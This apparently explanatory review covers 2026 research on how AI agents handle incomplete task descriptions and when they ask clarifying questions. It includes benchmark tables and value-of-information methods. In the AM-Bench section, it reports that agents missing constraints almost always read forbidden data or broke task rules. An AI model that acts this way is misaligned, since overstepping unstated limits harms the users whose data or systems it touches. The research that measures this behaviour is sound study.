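| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 |
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62 | 32 | 39 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 73 | 72 |

The sharpest contrast is on SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.2 recovered everything it had lost and Sonnet 4.5 recovered nothing. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81 per cent of its runs and Sonnet in 11 per cent. Sonnet's result is weak evidence of what the missing information was worth, because Sonnet rarely asked for it.

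GPT-5.2's full recovery may be partly an artefact. When it couldn't ask, it solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all of the other 69. This is what we would see if Pu and colleagues had sorted the variants by these same runs. GPT-5.2 even solved every divergent variant with part of the description missing, though it had solved only 84 per cent of the corresponding complete tasks. Some of its failures on the outcome-critical variants were probably bad luck, and a fresh set of runs would have reversed a few of them without any questions. (Sonnet solved 45 per cent of the same 31 variants without asking.)

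Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its average score for partial progress was 7 percentage points higher in the runs where it could have asked, which gives some idea of the noise. The other three models gained between 4.9 and 8.1 points on the same measure, so we can't attribute those gains to the answers. The gains on MCP-Atlas are much larger and harder to attribute to noise.

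### The gain from one more question

Pu and colleagues also report the gain per question, which appears to be the gain in percentage points divided by the total number of questions asked. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both solved 32 per cent more of the variants when they could ask questions, but GPT-5.2 asked far more of them, so it gained 0.07 points per question and Sonnet gained 0.17. A language model judged that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary detail in 38 per cent of the runs in which it asked anything.

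This figure is an average, but whether an agent should ask again depends on how much the next answer will add. We can estimate that from another experiment, in which Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet different notes about the user's time, then counted its questions and measured its gain in partial progress.

| What the agent read about the user | Questions | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per question | Gain per extra question |
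|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only if essential | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 | |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The last column is the extra gain in each row divided by the number of extra questions. The average is 0.10 points per question, but the final 80 questions added only 0.03 points each. A designer who would give up 0.05 points to avoid a question should prefer the agent that had no note. She should also prefer it to the agent that thought she was busy, although both have the same average. Some of these differences may be noise, since each row comes from a single set of 300 runs.

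Pu and colleagues say an ideal agent would ask for information when its value exceeds the burden on the user. They measured value and burden separately and left combining them to future work.

### Missing goals and missing restrictions

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "constraint" more narrowly, for rules about which actions the agent may take, what data it may access and what it must leave unchanged, so its constraints are much more like the rug. An agent that doesn't know which customers count as "top" will probably produce the wrong list, but one that doesn't know it should keep out of a folder can still finish the job.

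The researchers adapted 48 tasks and wrote seven descriptions of each. One description is complete, and each of the other six has an ambiguous or missing goal, context or set of constraints. They tested five models in four harnesses, the software that assembles a model's input and runs its tools. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

A run succeeds if it is both complete and compliant. It is complete if the agent produced the required result and carried out the required steps. It is compliant if the agent followed every rule in the full description, including any it never saw. In one task, the agent has to set the permissions on a directory. If it reads a forbidden credentials file, it fails on compliance even if the final permissions are right.

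| Description | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) | Estimated success with answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
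| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals reduced completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. Unclear context also left most tasks unfinished, and agents used the most text in this condition, probably because they spent longer searching for and comparing sources.

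Nobody answered the agents' questions, so some of the unfinished tasks are ones where an agent sensibly stopped to ask. To estimate the effect of replies, Huang and colleagues took every run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same model and harness's average result on the complete description. These estimates, shown in the last column of the table, are generous because they assume that one question about anything restores all the missing information.

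Answers raise estimated success most when the goal is missing, from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent. When constraints are missing, they raise it only from zero to 3.2 per cent. Agents with the complete description succeed about 76.5 per cent of the time, so a rise of 3.2 points means that agents asked in only about 4 per cent of runs. The same calculation gives about 30 per cent for missing goals.

This fits the behaviour of a literal agent. An agent without a goal can't finish, which shows it that something is missing, but nothing stops an agent when a restriction is missing. A literal agent therefore carries on without asking, like the robot that drove over the rug.

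Agents may have complied less because they took the description literally or because they lacked the missing information, and the results don't show how much each contributed. With the complete description, agents finished 77 per cent of the tasks and almost always followed the rules, so there was usually a way to finish without touching anything forbidden. An agent that suspected which tools might be forbidden could have avoided them and lost little, much as rolling up the rug does fairly well under either objective. For such an agent, full information would be worth very little, and nearly all of the loss would come from treating the description as complete. But if nothing about a tool suggested that it was forbidden, caution would not have helped, and the agent needed to be told.

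The 4.7 per cent is also not an estimate of how often agents respect unstated rules in ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues added tools that gave access to protected information or acted outside the task's rules. In the cases with missing constraints, they removed the sentence that told the agent not to access that information or break those rules.

The systems' rankings also changed. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success with complete descriptions and, on average, the lowest with incomplete ones. Tests in which nobody answers questions penalise systems that ask them. Agents using the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6 per cent of runs with incomplete descriptions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent for the other three harnesses. NullClaw trailed the Codex harness by 2.3 percentage points when nobody answered, but led it by an estimated 6.4 points when questions were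 answered.

Huang and colleagues mention other recent tests of how agents handle incomplete requests. UnderSpecBench gives agents unclear instructions for managing software systems and counts actions that affect the wrong target or go further than intended. AppWorld-UL checks whether agents in simulated applications ask for clarification and approval, and report when a request is impossible.

### Calculating what each fact is worth

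Removing a sentence from a task description and then running agents on the task shows how the omission affected those agents. Measuring the sentence's value requires a standard that doesn't depend on how well they coped. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) takes this standard from planning problems that an optimisation program can solve, such as delivery routes and nurse rosters.

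Each of their 43 tasks has an agent, an operator and a judge. The agent gets a short request and some incomplete records. The operator, a person or a simulation, has a few facts that are missing from the records. The judge has the complete problem and scores the agent's plan. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. Otherwise the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1.

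Suppose the agent knows everything relevant except whether a certain fact holds. Tang and colleagues define the value of that fact as

min over plans x of max( loss of x if the fact does not hold, loss of x if it does )

This is the minimax regret of a planner that has to commit to one plan, so it measures a worst case, not an expected gain. In the rug example, the long path loses 4 of a possible 10 points if the rug doesn't matter and none if it does. By this measure, knowing whether the rug matters is therefore worth 0.4.

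The value of a fact depends on what else the agent knows, so Tang and colleagues calculate a standalone value, for an agent that has only the records, and a conditional value, for an agent that has learned every other hidden fact. In one task, the agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. The records list vehicle 1's return deadline as 11:40, but today it is 10:00. Learning this has a standalone value of 0.353 but a conditional value of only 0.007, because the other facts already force nearly the same plan. An unrecorded rule that no ride may exceed 25 minutes has a standalone value of 0 and a conditional value of 0.141. Similarly, the answer about the creaky floorboards had no value until the robot also knew about the rug.

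Another task shows that a fact can matter a great deal to the user and still not be worth asking about. The agent has to blend sweets for the highest profit, but its records contain outdated prices. The best attainable profit is $2,800 with the true prices, and it would be $3,250 if the price of glucose syrup alone had not changed. The best blend is the same in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by learning the new glucose syrup price. The new price of maltose does change the best blend, and knowing it is worth 0.093.

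An optimisation program calculated these values exactly for 41 tasks and calculated bounds for the other two. The same formula applies to all 235 hidden facts, most of which concern the world rather than the objective. About half correct a number in the records, 18 per cent make something unavailable, 25 per cent add a constraint and 9 per cent change what the plan should optimise.

Many of the relevant facts have a twin, a similar fact about another object, which doesn't affect the best plan. In the shared-rides task, the twin is that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. An agent that asks about everything will learn relevant facts and twins equally often, while one that works out what its plan depends on should learn relevant facts more often than twins.

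| Model | Loss of first plan, all facts given | Loss of first plan, agent must ask | Questions per task | Relevant facts asked about | Twins asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.03 | 0.60 | 8.2 | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.06 | 0.80 | 3.9 | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.26 | 0.82 | 5.9 | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 2% | 0% |

Every model lost more from the missing facts than from all its errors in modelling and solving the complete problem. Most of the loss came from plans that nobody could carry out. The models that regularly asked questions favoured relevant facts only slightly, and this preference almost vanished on 17 larger problems. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on those problems, but they covered only 24 per cent of the relevant facts and 21 per cent of the twins.

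The agents could have done better with what they had. They could run an optimisation program, so they could have changed one entry in the records at a time and checked whether the best plan changed. Tang and colleagues suggest building an agent that ranks its questions by regret in this way. Such an agent would still have to guess which entries might be wrong and which rules might be missing.

The agents also seem to have planned as if their records were complete. On the eight easiest tasks, no fact had a conditional value above 0.235, yet GLM-5.3 Flash's first plans had an average loss of 0.89. The comparison isn't exact, because missing several facts at once can be worse than missing any one of them. But a loss that large suggests that the model neither requested the missing facts nor chose a plan that would still work if they were unexpected.

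After a rejection, the agent could revise its plan up to twice. With these revisions, GLM-5.3 Flash's average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62, though it had asked almost no questions. A rejection also provides information about what the operator needs, but only after the agent has committed to a plan, and a plan that has already sent out the lorries can't be undone. Tang and colleagues therefore use only the first plan to judge how well an agent asks questions.

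### Choosing questions by their estimated value

Two other methods make a language-model agent estimate the value of an answer before it asks a question. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026), a language model supplies most of the quantities in the formula for that value. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and writes a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. For each question, it predicts how the user would reply under each possibility. It then rereads the conversation with a simulated reply added and assigns new probabilities. If the best question is worth more than a fixed penalty for asking, the agent asks it and repeats the process with the real reply.

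The experimenters set the payoffs. In one game, the agent must identify an animal or a disease by asking yes-or-no questions, and a correct guess is worth 1 for the animal and 10 for the disease. Suppose an answer would raise the agent's chance of being right from 0.6 to 0.8. That answer is worth 0.2 for the animal and 2 for the disease, so with a penalty of 0.5 per question, the agent should ask only about the disease. An agent that asks until its confidence passes a fixed threshold would treat both cases alike.

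Dong and colleagues compared their method with four alternatives: never asking questions, asking a fixed number, telling the model to decide whether it was confident enough, and using a confidence threshold. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing game, flight recommendations and online shopping with details removed from the request. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned the alternatives by hand. In the guessing game with a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

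The method looks only one question ahead, which can be a serious weakness in a guessing game. Suppose the agent considers 100 animals equally likely, so an immediate guess is right with probability 0.01. After a truthful reply to any yes-or-no question whose answer is uncertain, a guess is right with probability 0.02 on average. The reply is worth 0.01 whether the question divides the animals in half or only asks if the animal is a cat. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the agent would guess at once, although seven well-chosen questions would identify the animal for a total penalty of 0.35. Information gain would at least favour the even split. The method can distinguish good questions from bad ones only when the agent's beliefs are uneven or the set of possibilities is small.

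Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a similar calculation but let the user correct the agent after it has acted. Acting then has information value too, because the agent can learn from the user's correction. If a wrong answer does no harm and the user will point out the mistake, answering first may be quicker than asking. This would not work when a mistake can't be undone, such as a robot ruining a rug.

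The REVOIR method keeps a few written guesses about what the user wants. A language model scores how well each guess fits the conversation, and these scores become probabilities. The same model proposes questions, simulates the replies and rates each possible action from 0 to 1 against each guess. In the question-answering tests, the penalty for a message is zero up to a word limit, then rises steadily with length to reach 1 at twice the limit.

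One test used ambiguous questions. When the agent's answer ended the conversation, REVOIR was more accurate than agents that reasoned in words about what to do next. A version that used information gain was nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked more questions. When users could correct the answers, REVOIR was the most accurate method and the only one that needed fewer clarifications in total than when its answer ended the conversation. More reasoning did not make up for the lack of REVOIR's calculation. An ordinary GPT-5.4-mini agent asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low, apparently because it spent the effort on composing an answer.

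In the other test, the agent prepared meals for people with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other people's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56.0 per cent of new users' preferences. An agent that earlier researchers had trained to ask good questions satisfied about 44 per cent and asked around five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked. More answers never make an ideal agent do worse if asking carries no penalty, so the agent that always asked must have chosen worse questions or used the replies poorly.

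### Simulated users, stated probabilities and assumed payoffs

Most of these results rest on simulated users, who are more helpful than real ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 per cent of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 per cent of the replies from an ordinary simulated operator. The simulation also made the agent look worse at asking for information and better at recovering from wrong plans. On the same 22 tasks, 48.5 per cent of the agent's first plans were impossible with the simulated operator, compared with 32.9 per cent with people, but slightly fewer of its final plans were impossible (6.1 against 7.6 per cent).

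They then built a simulated operator that imitates the people, and it withheld the correcting fact in 48 per cent of such replies. Using this operator instead of the ordinary simulated one changed individual scores but not the main result, because missing facts did far more damage than either operator's habits. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead compared their simulated users with human judges, who agreed with the simulation on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

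Even the people in Tang and colleagues' study had an easier job than a real designer. They could see the hidden facts and a check of each plan, and they had a tool that pointed to the relevant fact. They never had to work out what they wanted, and none of these tests measures how much effort that takes.

The proof that free information never hurts assumes that the agent's probabilities after a reply average out to its probabilities before. Both value-based methods get their updated probabilities by querying the language model again, which doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the rug not mattering, and considers asking whether the designer prefers tea or coffee. If the model's stated probabilities rise as a conversation gets longer, it might give 0.85 after either reply. The short path would then seem to be worth 7 points instead of 2, and the robot would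 value the answer at 1 point even though it is irrelevant to the rug. The probabilities also cover only the possibilities that the model generated. If none of REVOIR's guesses is close to what the user wants, the calculated value of a question may be far too low.

Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it has no confidence threshold to tune, but someone still has to set the value of a correct action and the penalty for a question. Only the ratio of the two affects the agent's choice. A designer may have no clear idea of that ratio, and the experimenters assumed one. In the meal test, the penalty was 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, so almost any useful question was worth asking. REVOIR still asked few questions, but the test doesn't show how it would weigh a user's time under a realistic penalty.

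An assumed payoff can also leave out what the agent should ask about. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents completed about as many tasks without knowing the constraints as when they knew them, but no run without them counted as a success. An agent that measured only completion would conclude that knowing the constraints was worth nothing.
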